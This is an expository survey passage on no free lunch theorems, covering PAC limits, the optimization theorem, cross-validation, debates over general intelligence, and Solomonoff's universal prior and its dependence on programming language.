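PAC learning requires one sample size that works for all distributions, while consistency lets the necessary sample size depend on the distribution. A learner can therefore be consistent despite the no free lunch theorem. Enough data will bring its error down for any fixed N, even though at any fixed sample size n, some N is large enough to keep the error near 50%.

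So universal consistency does not guarantee any rate of convergence. Luc Devroye proved that convergence can be arbitrarily slow even on a single distribution. For any method and any sequence of error levels that starts low enough and falls to zero, however slowly, there is a distribution without noise on which the method's expected error never drops below the sequence.

Rare inputs can make learning very slow. Suppose there are infinitely many inputs, each labeled by a coin flip, and the j-th most common has probability proportional to 1/j^γ, with γ > 1. If a learner memorizes n examples and guesses elsewhere, its expected error is half the total probability of the unseen inputs, which falls roughly as n^(−(γ−1)/γ). Halving the error takes four times as much data when γ = 2 and 2,048 times as much when γ = 1.1. If the probabilities are instead proportional to 1/(j (ln j)²), the error falls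 roughly as 1/ln n, so halving it requires squaring the number of examples, for instance from a thousand to a million.

A learner can approach the Bayes error by enlarging its hypothesis class as data come in, for example by fitting polynomials of slowly increasing degree. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf explain that there are rates for the estimation error that hold for every distribution, but none for the approximation error. Knowing how fast the approximation error shrinks requires an assumption about the distribution, such as smooth labels or inputs that lie near a low-dimensional surface.

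### Infinite sequences

Even with unlimited data, no learner is universal if the task has no fixed distribution to converge to. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, considers learners that read an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s and predict each digit before seeing it. A learner succeeds on a sequence if it makes only finitely many errors.

After the learner's last error, every digit matches its prediction, so the learner's method and the finite string of digits up to that point determine the whole sequence. There are only countably many finite strings (they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), so every learner succeeds on only countably many sequences and fails on uncountably many. This comparison uses no probabilities or weights.

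Reversing all of a learner's predictions gives another learner that succeeds on none of the same sequences. But unlike in the average-case theorem, a learner can improve here without giving anything up. Suppose learner A fails on the binary digits of π. Learner B starts with A's predictions, switches to the digits of π after an error, and switches back after the next. If either source eventually stops making errors, B settles on a source that makes no more. So B succeeds wherever A does, and also on π. The same method can then improve B, so there is always a better learner.

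Belot also considers a more lenient standard that allows infinitely many errors as long as their share goes to zero. Each learner then succeeds on uncountably many sequences. For example, a learner that always predicts 1 succeeds on every sequence whose digits are all 1 except possibly in positions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. But the set of successes is still *meagre*, which means small in a topological sense that can be defined by a game. Two players build an infinite sequence by taking turns adding finite strings of digits. One wants the learner to succeed on the result, and the opponent wants it to fail. The set of successes is meagre exactly when the opponent has a strategy that always wins. The opponent can win here by adding digits that the learner gets wrong, on each turn, until errors make up at least half of the sequence so far.

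A meagre set can still be highly probable, however. With fair coin flips, the share of 1s approaches one half with probability 1, but the sequences with this property form a meagre set. Belot's proofs use the fact that every probability distribution over sequences puts all of its probability on some meagre set. A learner could therefore succeed on every sequence the world produces, even though the set of all sequences on which it succeeds is meagre. We have reason to expect this only if we assume something about the source of the sequences. For instance, if the digits come from repeated tosses of one biased coin, estimating the bias is straightforward.

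### Concentrated inputs

The bad distribution in the PAC theorem makes 2m inputs equally likely, which real inputs rarely are. Suzuki and Wang therefore limit how evenly the inputs may be spread. They measure the spread by *Rényi entropy*, which for a distribution Q and a number α between 0 and 1 is

H_α(Q) = ln(Σ Q(x)^α) / (1 − α)

The exponential of H_α is an effective number of inputs. It equals N if N inputs are equally likely and approaches 1 as the probability concentrates on a single input.

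Their theorem permits only input distributions with an effective number of at most 2n, but the target can still be any labeling of the inputs. Every learner with n examples still fails on some permitted distribution and target, by the same margins as before. The proof applies the old theorem to 2n inputs from the larger set, since 2n equally likely inputs have an effective number of exactly 2n. This extends the old theorem only a little, because the worst case is still a uniform distribution on fewer inputs.

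Conversely, Suzuki and Wang also prove that if n is sufficiently larger than the effective number of different examples, the gap between true and training error is probably small, however many parameters the model has. This holds for deterministic learners that ignore the order of their examples, so it does not yet cover stochastic gradient descent. They use the result to explain why networks that fit random labels do badly on new data. With ten classes, random labels multiply the effective number of different examples by ten.

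This probably explains little about photographs. The main term in their bound is Σ Q(z)^α / n^(1−α), where z is an input together with its label. The probability that a new example is missing from the training set is at most this term. So whenever the bound is small, nearly all new examples are exact repeats of training examples, and a learner could do well by memorizing. Photographs hardly ever repeat exactly, so the bound gives no useful limit for networks trained on CIFAR-10 with either true or random labels. Suzuki and Wang conclude that their theory can't account for the success of existing large models, since estimating the entropy reliably would take at least as much data as learning does.

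## Which conclusions do not follow from the theorems?

In 1995, Wolpert summarized the average-case theorem as "all algorithms are equivalent, on average" (quoted by Sterkenburg and Grünwald). It is easy to leave out "on average", but the claim is false without it. Other popular conclusions, about practice, scientific method or intelligence, keep this qualifier but still do not follow from the theorem.

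### Are all algorithms equally good in practice?

*When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (McDermott, 2019) reviews how researchers have interpreted the theorems. Oltean thought that such "breakthrough theories should have produced dramatic changes" in the field of search algorithms. Others warned against "nihilistic" interpretations, which hold that there is no point in preferring one algorithm to another.

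The theorems do not imply that all learning algorithms perform equally well on the targets people meet, because the theorems average over all possible targets. In his 1996 paper, Wolpert wrote that he was not claiming that all algorithms are equivalent "in practice, in the real world", and he attributed their unequal success there to an unequal distribution of targets.

The theorem limits what a good track record establishes. Wolpert imagines two professors, Smith and Jones, who each supply a search algorithm for every problem they receive. Smith's algorithms have won most of the contests so far. Someone who predicts that Smith will win the next one is acting as a learner, with problems as inputs and winners as labels. The opposite learner predicts that Jones will start winning. The two learners do equally well when averaged over all possible outcomes of the remaining contests. A record of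 past wins is therefore evidence about new problems only if we assume that the new problems resemble the old ones. *Social Algorithms* (2018) notes that nearly all published comparisons of search algorithms use a few algorithms and usually fewer than 100 test problems. Unless we assume that other problems resemble those, such a comparison ranks the algorithms only on the problems tested.

### The theorem about optimization

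Wolpert and William Macready published a separate theorem in 1997, and many of the misreadings come from it. It concerns *objective functions*, which assign a cost to every candidate solution, such as a length to every possible delivery route. A search algorithm tries one candidate at a time and sees its cost. It may use the costs it has seen to choose the next candidate, but it never tries the same one twice and has no other information about the function. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give a formal statement, which amounts to this:

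*Take any two search algorithms, any number of tries and any measure of performance. Each level of performance occurs for equally many of the possible objective functions under both algorithms.*

On average, an algorithm that moves towards higher costs finds low costs just as well as one that moves towards lower costs. As in the learning theorem, this is because the next candidate can still have any cost, whatever costs the algorithm has found so far.

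A learner has to predict labels for inputs it hasn't seen, whereas a search algorithm only has to find a good candidate and can choose where to look. The search theorem also holds for every performance measure based on the objective values the algorithm observes, but the learning theorem fails for some loss functions, such as squared distance.

Later researchers showed that algorithms tie on a smaller set of equally likely functions if and only if the set is *closed under permutation*. This means that rearranging a function's costs among the candidates always gives another function in the set. For example, suppose exactly one of four candidates is good. The table gives the number of tries that two algorithms need to find it.

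| Good candidate | Search order 1, 2, 3, 4 | Search order 4, 3, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Average over all four | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Average if 4 is never good | 2 | 3 |

The set of four functions is closed under permutation, so every search order takes the same number of tries on average. More generally, Igel and Toussaint show that if g of N candidates are good, every algorithm needs (N + 1)/(g + 1) tries on average. With a million candidates of which 100 are good, that is about 9,900 tries. If candidate 4 is never good, the set is no longer closed under permutation, and the first algorithm is better.

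The learning theorem has different conditions from the search theorem. Search algorithms perform equally well on average over the same four functions, but learners can perform differently. Suppose a learner sees that candidate 1 is not good and must label the other three. It gets one label wrong if it answers "not good" for all three, and two wrong if it answers "good" for all three.

Practical problems usually break the condition. If costs change only gradually between neighbouring candidates, some rearrangement would put the highest cost next to the lowest, so the set isn't closed. Igel and Toussaint prove this for limits on steepness and on the number of *local minima*, candidates that are better than all their neighbours. McDermott cites proofs that the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities, isn't closed either. Ten cities allow 181,440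 round trips, but the 45 distances between pairs of cities determine all of their lengths, so a random shuffle of the lengths would almost never match any possible set of distances.

Igel and Toussaint also argue, less convincingly, that closed sets are extremely rare. With four candidates and two possible costs, only 31 of the 65,535 non-empty sets of functions are closed. McDermott reports Whitley and Watson's objection that any particular set, including the one we care about, is improbable if we pick sets at random. Igel and Toussaint's argument treats all sets of functions as equally probable, which is no more realistic than treating all functions as equally probable.

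Unequal probabilities don't always make one search algorithm better than another on average. Igel and Toussaint prove that all search algorithms perform equally on average whenever functions that are rearrangements of each other are equally probable. This would be true even if functions with one good candidate were a thousand times as common as functions with two.

For functions of real numbers, *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) finds that such ties occur only in a few extreme cases. An earlier paper by Auger and Teytaud claimed that there are none, but Rowe and colleagues attributed that result to framing the problem incorrectly.

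These exceptions show that some algorithms differ by some measure, but none of them identifies a good algorithm. Igel and Toussaint call this a "free appetizer" instead of a free lunch.

### Does every problem need its own algorithm?

*Social Algorithms* draws the usual lesson from the 1997 theorem, that no single algorithm is the most efficient for all types of problems. This is correct if "all types" includes every possible objective function. McDermott objects to the stronger claim that an algorithm must be specialized to a problem domain to do well. He points out that people rarely define "domain", and that a general-purpose algorithm may already be specialized to the problems anyone wants to solve.

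If an algorithm beats blind search by 10 percentage points on one function in a thousand, the theorems require it to do worse by only 0.01 points on average over the rest. Most of the rest have no structure, so all algorithms do about equally well on them. The algorithm can do worse on what McDermott calls deceptive functions, whose structure leads it away from good candidates, and this doesn't matter if nobody needs to solve those.

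An algorithm has to suit the problems it is used on, but one algorithm can suit a great many problems, and nobody has to design the match deliberately. Wolpert thinks years of work on the travelling salesman problem have presumably produced algorithms suited to the distribution of routes researchers care about, even though that distribution remains implicit.

### Cross-validation and its opposite

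Wolpert imagines two scientists choosing from the same list of candidate learning algorithms. One uses *cross-validation*, which picks the algorithm that does best on held-out examples, and the other uses *anti-cross-validation*, which picks the one that does worst. Both procedures turn a training set into predictions, so both are learning algorithms and the average-case theorem applies to them. Wolpert concludes that we have no a priori basis for preferring the first scientist's predictions. He admits that it is difficult to construct targets on which anti-cross-validation wins, and that he can't imagine a scientist who would choose it. In his view, our preference for cross-validation must correspond to some prior over targets that nobody has managed to write down.

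Sterkenburg and Grünwald think it is misleading to say that the two methods are equally justified. They analyze a simple version that trains m candidates on the first half of n examples and tests them on the second half. If the examples are independent draws from any one distribution, then

expected true error after cross-validation ≤ expected true error of the best candidate + √(ln m / n)

With 100 candidates and 10,000 examples, the last term is about 2 percentage points. Anti-cross-validation does at most 2 points better than the worst candidate. If the best candidate has an expected error of 10% and the worst 40%, cross-validation's expected error is at most 12% and anti-cross-validation's is at least 38%.

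Both this result and the theorem are correct, and a large example shows why they are compatible. Suppose there are a million equally common inputs with random labels. Nearly every candidate then mislabels about half of them, so cross-validation gains little by choosing between candidates. Suppose two candidates each mislabel exactly 500,000 inputs, and on 5,000 held-out inputs the first makes 2,450 errors and the second 2,550. Cross-validation picks the first and anti-cross-validation picks the second. On the other 995,000 inputs, the first makes 497,550 errors and the second 497,450, so anti-cross-validation does better by 0.01 percentage points. Averaged over all targets, a huge number of these small advantages offset cross-validation's larger gains on the rare targets where one candidate is much better and cross-validation finds it. The tie on average is therefore no reason to expect a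 tie when the candidates differ substantially in accuracy.

Wolpert objects that guarantees of this kind use the true error instead of the off-training-set error. He also objects that they fix the target and average over possible training sets, although a scientist knows the training set and not the target. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer the first objection by arguing that the two errors are nearly equal in many realistic settings. The second objection is part of an old dispute between Bayesian and non-Bayesian statistics that a bound can't settle.

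Cross-validation can still mislead in practice. The guarantee requires that new examples come from the same distribution as the old ones. It also only compares the chosen candidate with others on the list, so the chosen one will be bad if they all are.

### Algorithms that take a model as input

Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend cross-validation using a general distinction between *data-only* and *model-dependent* algorithms. A data-only algorithm needs only a training set to make predictions, while a model-dependent algorithm also needs a model from its user, such as a class of functions or a prior. The theorems apply to data-only algorithms, but many standard methods are model-dependent.

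One such method is *empirical risk minimization*, which returns the function in a given class F that makes the fewest training errors. Its guarantee is

expected true error ≤ lowest true error in F + √(ln |F| / (2n))

where |F| is the number of functions in the class. For conjunctions of 100 yes/no attributes and 10,000 examples, the last term is 7.4 percentage points. Unlike the PAC guarantee for conjunctions in the previous section, this one holds even if the target isn't a conjunction, though the best conjunction may then be poor. An algorithm that picks the function with the most training errors comes within 7.4 points of the worst conjunction instead. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that the first method is justified *relative to the model*: anyone with reason to believe that the class contains a good function also has reason to trust the method.

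They treat Bayesian learning in the same way, with the prior as part of the input. If the prior expresses someone's actual beliefs, Bayes' rule gives the predictions with the lowest expected error by those beliefs. If the person chose the prior for convenience, the posterior is still guaranteed to concentrate around the true distribution, provided the model contains that distribution and the prior is suitable.

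This also changes the comparison with Hume, who thought that all inductive reasoning relies on one principle. The philosopher Elliott Sober replied that every inference needs some assumption, but different inferences can need different ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald likewise deny that machine learning depends on a single assumption about the world. A bank that predicts loan defaults and a laboratory that classifies cells can each defend its model with its own evidence.

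They acknowledge that this doesn't solve Hume's problem. The evidence for a model depends on earlier inferences, which have their own assumptions, and tracing these back soon leads outside machine learning.

Deep learning fits the distinction poorly, as they also acknowledge, because it is hard to separate the method from the model. If the model is every function that the small Inception network can represent, the guarantee is useless, because with 1,649,402 weights of 32 bits each and 50,000 training images, its last term is about 19, while an error rate can't exceed 1. If the model also includes the optimizer's bias toward some of those functions, no user has written that model down.

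### Is general intelligence impossible?

*The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), by the deep-learning researcher François Chollet, uses the no free lunch theorem to argue against general intelligence. No problem-solving algorithm beats chance across all possible problems, so Chollet held that intelligence is always specialized for particular ones. This was part of his case against the idea that an AI could rapidly improve itself far beyond human abilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of such an AI, replied that year that the theorem averages over possible worlds that are nearly all disordered, while an intelligent system only has to do well in our own, which is highly ordered.

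Yann LeCun, another deep-learning researcher, revived the argument in 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his view that human intelligence is highly specialized and that its generality is "simply an illusion". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, developed this into a case against artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a goal. The paper argues that evolution made people good at the tasks that mattered for survival, and that we don't notice the other tasks. Even Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best chess player in history, is good only by human standards, since programs on ordinary computers play far better.

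They then argue that definitions of AGI limited to what humans can do aren't really general, and that definitions covering everything computable are infeasible because of the no free lunch theorem. In their resource-based version of the theorem, a system that divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks has energy approaching zero for each, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will do better at those. They expect that an AI for folding both proteins and laundry won't match a specialist at either. They propose instead an AI that can learn to surpass humans at any human task, and can learn useful tasks beyond human abilities, with its learning speed as the measure.

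Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already answered LeCun in December 2025. He accepted that any finite system must specialize to some degree in the problems it learns from, but accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with *universal* intelligence, which means acting intelligently in every computable environment. Hassabis considers a system general if its architecture could learn anything computable "given enough time and memory (and data)". He thinks brains and today's large AI models both approximately meet this definition. He also found it remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess. Goldfeder and colleagues respond that, whatever brains could do in principle, their finite memory, time and attention limit them to a tiny fraction of possible problems.

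The theorem is too weak to support Chollet's and LeCun's arguments, because it does not limit how many useful tasks one system can master. It rules out beating chance on average over all problems, almost all of which are noise that nobody wants to solve. A system could fail on all of those and still be better than every person at every task people care about.

In the separate energy argument, each task's share goes to zero only if the system divides its energy evenly. A system that spends half its energy on the first task, a quarter on the second and so on gives every task some. More importantly, what the system learns on one task can help it with others. Goldfeder and colleagues grant that learning related tasks together can help, but they also cite cases in which tasks interfere with each other. Whether protein and laundry tasks interfere is an empirical question, and averaging over all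 functions cannot answer it.

Hassabis's claim about what an architecture could learn is also weaker than it sounds, because with finitely many possible inputs, even a program that memorizes examples can learn any target given enough data. With 100 yes/no attributes and no restriction on the target, that can mean at least 2⁹⁹ examples, as the previous section showed. What a system can learn from a realistic amount of data depends on how many important problems suit the same inductive bias. Neither side's argument from principle establishes how many do, and much of the remaining dispute is about what to call "general".

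### Are the theorems irrelevant?

At the other extreme, some researchers dismiss the theorems. The AI theorist Marcus Hutter has called the optimization theorem a "myth" with little practical importance because, as McDermott quotes him, we usually don't care about "white noise functions". McDermott largely agrees, arguing that researchers can often ignore the theorems without stating an assumption for each problem. He defends this with the *anthropic principle*, the idea that we can only observe a world in which observers are possible.

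Hutter is right that the uniform average doesn't describe real problems, but we can't infer from this which algorithm to use, because a non-uniform distribution can still be bad for a given learner. If every target were the rule "odd" from the example of the eight figures, the distribution would be as far from uniform as possible. Yet after the first four examples, the learner restricted to conjunctions would be wrong about all four remaining figures, which is worse than flipping a coin.

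Wolpert extends the point to every possible distribution over targets. For the eight figures, a distribution is a list of 256 probabilities that add up to 1. If all such lists count equally, each target's average probability is 1/256 by symmetry, so all learners tie again. Any learner that does better than another under some distributions must do correspondingly worse under the rest. In 1996, he therefore put the burden of proof on an algorithm's users to show that the true distribution favours it.

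Sterkenburg and Grünwald respond that this only moves the uniform assumption up a level, from targets to distributions over targets. They put the burden of proof on Wolpert, who hasn't shown that equal weights are appropriate at either level. They also doubt that learning problems are drawn from any objective distribution. They consider Wolpert's weaker claim from 1992, that a completely random universe can't be ruled out a priori, easier to defend.

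Giraud-Carrier and Provost proposed a compromise in 2005, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald discuss. The "weak assumption of machine learning" is that the problems we meet are not uniformly distributed. The strong assumption is that we know their distribution, explicitly or implicitly, well enough for that knowledge to be useful. Wolpert accepts the weak assumption, so it can't settle the disagreement. Only the strong assumption helps us choose an algorithm, and it needs evidence about the problems at hand.

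Rejecting the uniform average also does not refute the PAC theorem. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject that average but still accept that no data-only algorithm succeeds on every problem where some other algorithm succeeds.

These limits are useful for testing explanations of why a learner generalizes. An explanation that leaves out the targets is incomplete, because it would apply equally to random targets, on which no learner beats chance. For example, a wide enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, but this doesn't explain why networks generalize, although people sometimes cite it as the reason. It describes what networks can represent, and would be true even if they never generalized. Some older methods have the same property and often perform much worse. A complete explanation has to identify the functions networks tend to learn and provide evidence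 that real targets are among them.

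## Can a prior over programs escape the theorems?

Anyone who rejects the uniform average over targets must choose other weights. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff, a founder of algorithmic information theory, proposed weighting every computer program by its length, so that short programs count most. Defenders call this prior universal because programs can express any pattern a computer could detect, so nobody has to design a separate prior for images, text or any other kind of data. Critics object that no computer can calculate it, and that a program's length depends on the programming language.

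### Most targets have no pattern

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of 0s and 1s is the length in bits of the shortest program, in a fixed language, that outputs it. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) give the example of a string of a million 1s, which the phrase "one million ones" describes completely. A record of a million coin tosses would probably take about a million bits to describe.

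Very few strings have a description much shorter than themselves. The number of programs with at most n − c bits is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−c) = 2^(n−c+1) − 1

There are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−c+1) programs of at most n−c bits, and each program outputs at most one string. The share of strings that can be shortened by c bits or more is therefore less than 2^(n−c+1) / 2^n = 2^(1−c). This bound is one string in 512 for c = 10 and about one in 6 × 10²⁹ for c = 100.

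A target function with two labels is also a string of this kind. With 1,000 possible inputs in a fixed order, the target is a list of 1,000 labels, and fewer than one target in 6 × 10²⁹ has a program of 900 bits or less. The uniform average in Wolpert's theorem is therefore almost entirely an average over targets with no pattern to find. If a learner were right about every unseen input for all the targets that compress to 900 bits, the theorem would require its average accuracy on the rest to be below one half, but by less than 10⁻³⁰.

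### Solomonoff's prior and its guarantee

Solomonoff's prior uses a machine that reads a program bit by bit and writes its output bit by bit, without ever revising what it has written. Suppose that coin tosses decide the bits of the program. The *universal prior* of a string x is the probability that the output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p)

The sum runs over the programs p whose output begins with x, leaving out any program that merely adds bits to a shorter one on the list. A 10-bit program contributes 1/1,024 and a 30-bit program about a billionth. After seeing x, the predictor gives the next digit a probability of M(x1)/M(x) of being a 1. Every program that fits the data so far still counts, but shorter ones count more. (The probabilities of 0 and 1 can add up to slightly less than one because some programs stop writing. Rescaling fixes this.)

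The guarantee concerns *log loss*. If a predictor gives probability p to the digit that actually comes next, its log loss is −log₂ p bits. This is 1 bit for a probability of 50%, 0.15 bits for 90% and 6.6 bits for 1%. The total over a sequence equals −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave to the whole sequence. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a short proof for mixtures of predictors, which works as follows here:

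1. Take any computable predictor Q, with a program of ℓ bits. The universal prior is a weighted average of predictors, and Q's weight in it is about 2^(−ℓ).
2. The average can't be smaller than one of its parts, so M(x) ≥ 2^(−ℓ) × Q(x) for every sequence x.
3. Taking −log₂ of both sides gives

total loss of M ≤ total loss of Q + ℓ

The "about" in step 1 stands for an additive constant that depends on the programming language. Up to that constant, the inequality holds for every sequence, wherever it comes from.

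For example, suppose 90% of the digits in a sequence are 1s, and Q always gives a 1 a probability of 90%. Over a million digits, Q's total loss is about 469,000 bits, compared with a million bits for a predictor that always gives a 1 a probability of 50%. If Q's program is 1,000 bits long, the universal predictor's loss is at most about 470,000 bits. Over 1,000 digits, the same bound is 1,469 bits, which is useless because the 50% predictor loses only 1,000.

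If a 1,000-bit program prints the sequence exactly, the corresponding predictor has no loss, so the universal predictor loses at most about 1,000 bits in total, however long the sequence is. Each wrong guess adds at least one bit to the loss, because the universal predictor gave the true digit a probability of at most one half. It therefore makes at most about 1,000 errors. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) points out that this bound gives no guarantee if the sequence is shorter than its shortest program.

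None of this contradicts the earlier theorems. Belot showed that a learner can make finitely many errors on only countably many sequences, and programs can print only countably many. On a patternless sequence, every predictor with a short program loses at least about one bit per digit, so the guarantee implies only that the universal predictor isn't much worse than assigning probability one half to each digit.

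### A free lunch for simple targets

Solomonoff's predictor receives the right answer after each guess, and its guarantee limits how many errors it makes but not when they occur. A classifier gets its training labels at the start and no feedback afterwards. Lattimore and Hutter therefore studied off-training-set error directly, with targets drawn from a rescaled version of the universal prior.

They first proved that a free lunch exists. Suppose there are 2^n inputs and the learner has seen the labels of all but k of them. If n is large enough, some learner has an average error below 1/2 on the remaining k. The proof constructs one:

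1. If the training labels are not all 1s, the learner gives every unseen input the same label. On any target, the error of answering all 0s and the error of answering all 1s add up to 1, so the better choice has an average error of at most 1/2.
2. If the training labels are all 1s, the learner answers 1 everywhere. It makes no errors if the target is "always 1". This target keeps a fixed share of the prior however large n is, because one short program prints 1s forever.
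3. The other 2^k − 1 targets that fit have a 0 at some unseen input. Their programs usually need about n more bits to specify where, so their share of the prior shrinks towards zero as n grows.
4. For large n, the gain in step 2 therefore outweighs the possible losses in step 3.

With a million inputs, n is about 20, so an exception at a typical position makes a target roughly a million times less probable. Step 3 doesn't cover every choice of unseen inputs, because an exception at the first input is easy to describe.

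Lattimore and Hutter call their own result "extremely weak". The learner has to see nearly all the labels first, and even then the improvement over guessing may be tiny.

Their second result is more useful. It concerns a learner that returns the simplest function that fits its training set, where the complexity of a function is roughly the length of the shortest program that computes the labels when given the inputs. If the training inputs are a small random share of a large and easily described set, then approximately

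off-training-set error < 2 × complexity of the target / number of training examples

For a target of 1,000 bits and 100,000 examples, the limit is 2%. The exact formula also contains two constants that Lattimore and Hutter put at around 100 to 500 bits each, which add at most one percentage point. With 2,000 examples, the limit is 100%, which is uninformative.

The proof uses the fact that a random choice of training inputs has no short description. The learner's function agrees with the target on every training input, so any input where the two functions disagree can't have been in the training set. If they disagreed often, this would rule out many inputs, and because both functions are simple, we could use them to describe the choice of training inputs in fewer bits than a random choice needs.

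Random selection of the training examples is essential. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of labeling each of the 16 four-bit strings with its first bit. A learner that sees only the eight strings that start with 0 will probably settle on "always 0" and be wrong about the other eight.

The PAC theorem still applies to this learner, but the targets on which it fails need programs whose length grows in proportion to the number of examples. Its success in practice therefore depends on whether real targets are simple. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, likewise conclude that a preference for low complexity is enough for learning from low-complexity data. Lattimore and Hutter accept that this preference is a bias, but consider it universal because it favours no kind of structured problem over another.

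### Why no program can compute the prior

Calculating M(x) exactly requires knowing which programs will eventually output x, and no program can determine this for all the others. Running more programs for longer gives an estimate of M(x) that rises towards the true value. But a prediction is the ratio of two such estimates, so it can move in either direction. Sterkenburg notes that these approximations converge, but with no guarantee that the next one is better than the last. Anyone who needs a prediction must stop at some point, and using a computable rule for stopping gives up the universal guarantee.

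No cleverer computable method can have the same guarantee either, as the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963. For any computable predictor, a program can build a sequence by always adding a digit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 50%. The predictor then loses at least one bit on every digit, while the program that builds the sequence could predict it without loss, so the difference between them grows without limit.

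Ebtekar and colleagues describe an approximation that competes with every short and fast program. It gives each possible n-bit beginning of a program a 2^(−n) share of the computing time. To compete with a 1,000-bit program, it would have to run about 2^1000 (roughly 10^301) times as long as that program. The universal prior can therefore serve only as a standard of comparison, though researchers have trained networks to imitate it using the output of random programs.

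### Simple in which language?

By the *invariance theorem*, the choice of programming language changes a string's Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant. A program written in one language also runs in another if an interpreter precedes it, so the two complexities differ by at most the length of an interpreter. As Leike and Hutter explain, a change of language therefore changes the number of errors on a computable sequence only by a constant. If the constant is a few hundred bits, it has little effect over a million digits.

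The constant matters a great deal for small problems. In the example with remainders modulo 19, a learner saw that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and two rules fit these examples but disagreed about 0. Listing the values of any function on these 19 numbers takes only about 81 bits, so a constant of 100 bits exceeds the complexity of every such function.

Suppose that in an ordinary language the program for "return x" has 20 bits and the program for the longer rule has 60. In a second language, a program that starts with 1 computes the longer rule, and a program that starts with 0 runs the remaining bits as a program in the first language. The second language can express everything the first can.

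| Rule | Prediction for 0 | Length and weight, ordinary language | Length and weight, second language |
|---|---|---|---|
| return x | 0 | 20 bits, 1 in a million | 21 bits, 1 in two million |
| return x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11), modulo 19 | 9 | 60 bits, 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 bit, 1 in 2 |

After the three examples, a learner using the ordinary language favours "return x" over the other rule by about a trillion to one, while a learner using the second language favours the other rule by about a million to one. If the next example maps 0 to 0, the second learner loses about 20 bits on that prediction and then agrees with the first. Its total loss is within the guarantee's 21-bit limit, so a learner can satisfy the guarantee and still be almost certain of a wrong answer.

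Ebtekar and colleagues conclude from such cases that any prior becomes a preference for short descriptions if each function gets a code about −log₂(its prior weight) bits long. They also cite Leike and Hutter for the result that universal priors can distribute their probability arbitrarily over sequences of any fixed finite length. So for any finite dataset and any prediction, some universal language favours that prediction.

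A predictor recovers from a bad choice of programming language because it keeps seeing the correct answers, but an agent that chooses its own actions may not recover. For an arbitrary policy, Leike and Hutter construct a universal prior that gives high probability to a world where any departure from the policy brings zero reward forever. As long as the policy's expected reward isn't too low, an agent with this prior never departs from it, so it never learns that departing doesn't have this consequence.

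Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, combines the objection about language with the one about computability. In a language like Python, a program that prints 0s forever is shorter than one that prints ten 0s and then 1s. In a "gruesome" language, named after Goodman's grue, the second program is shorter, and a learner may predict a 1 after ten 0s. Solomonoff's defenders reply that the predictions from different languages converge as data accumulate. They answer the objection that the prior is incomputable by pointing out that computable approximations exist. Neth argues that these two replies can't be used together, because the computable approximations do not always converge with each other.

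The first reply is also weaker than it sounds. Sterkenburg notes that for any two universal priors, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge. He finds the second reply almost empty, because any computable method counts as an approximation of the universal prior under some choice of language and time limit. The language only has to prevent every other method from running within the time limit.

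Someone who has an independent reason to regard one language as natural avoids Neth's dilemma. But in 2009, *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* described formally identifying natural machines as the most important open problem in the field, and probably the hardest.

Sterkenburg also doubts that the guarantee supports a preference for simplicity. The proof above requires only that Q have positive weight. A predictor with a weight of one in a million outperforms the mixture by at most 20 bits, whether it got this weight for being short or for any other reason. Since the weights can't add up to more than one, only finitely many programs can weigh more than one in a million, so all sufficiently long programs must have small weights. This forces a preference for short programs in the long run, but it leaves open how to rank any finite set of programs, including the two rules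 in the table.

### Replacing simplicity by accessibility

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that simplicity has no absolute meaning and propose measuring *accessibility* instead. Information is accessible to a learner if a short pointer is enough to retrieve it. For example, someone who has never heard of *Hamlet* needs the whole text, someone with an internet connection needs only a short command, and someone who knows the play by heart needs only the words "Text of Hamlet". Ebtekar and colleagues call everything a learner already has the learner's *information vantage point*.

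To formalize this, they let the machine read a store of information q in addition to its program. M^q(x) is the probability that a random program outputs a sequence beginning with x when it can consult q. If q contains an interpreter for the learner's usual language, a short program can run it, so the language of the underlying machine matters less.

Their main theorem compares M^q with any rival predictor, whose code is p:

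total loss of M^q − total loss of the rival ≤ I + constant

I = log₂ (M^(p,q)(x) / M^q(x))

Here M^(p,q) can read both q and the rival's code. So I is the number of bits the universal predictor would save on the data x by reading the rival's code. The constant depends only on the underlying machine, and they argue that a suitable choice of machine keeps it small.

Solomonoff's original bound uses the length of the rival's program, which can be far greater than the information the program contains about the data. For example, the weights of the small Inception network take up about 53 million bits. If a rival's code contains that many random weights, the rival could win by 53 million bits or more under the original bound. The weights add almost nothing to the new bound, since random numbers don't help predict labels. But if a rival's code contains the results of 10,000 future coin flips, I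 is about 10,000 bits, and the rival can win by that much.

A second theorem limits what a programmer can do about this. Suppose a short program r writes the rival's code, possibly using random numbers. On average, the code then contains at most about r's length in bits of information about x beyond what is in q. The theorem also implies that the chance of exceeding this by 20 bits is at most one in a million, up to a constant factor. So a programmer with no information beyond q can't expect to write a predictor that does much better than M^q.

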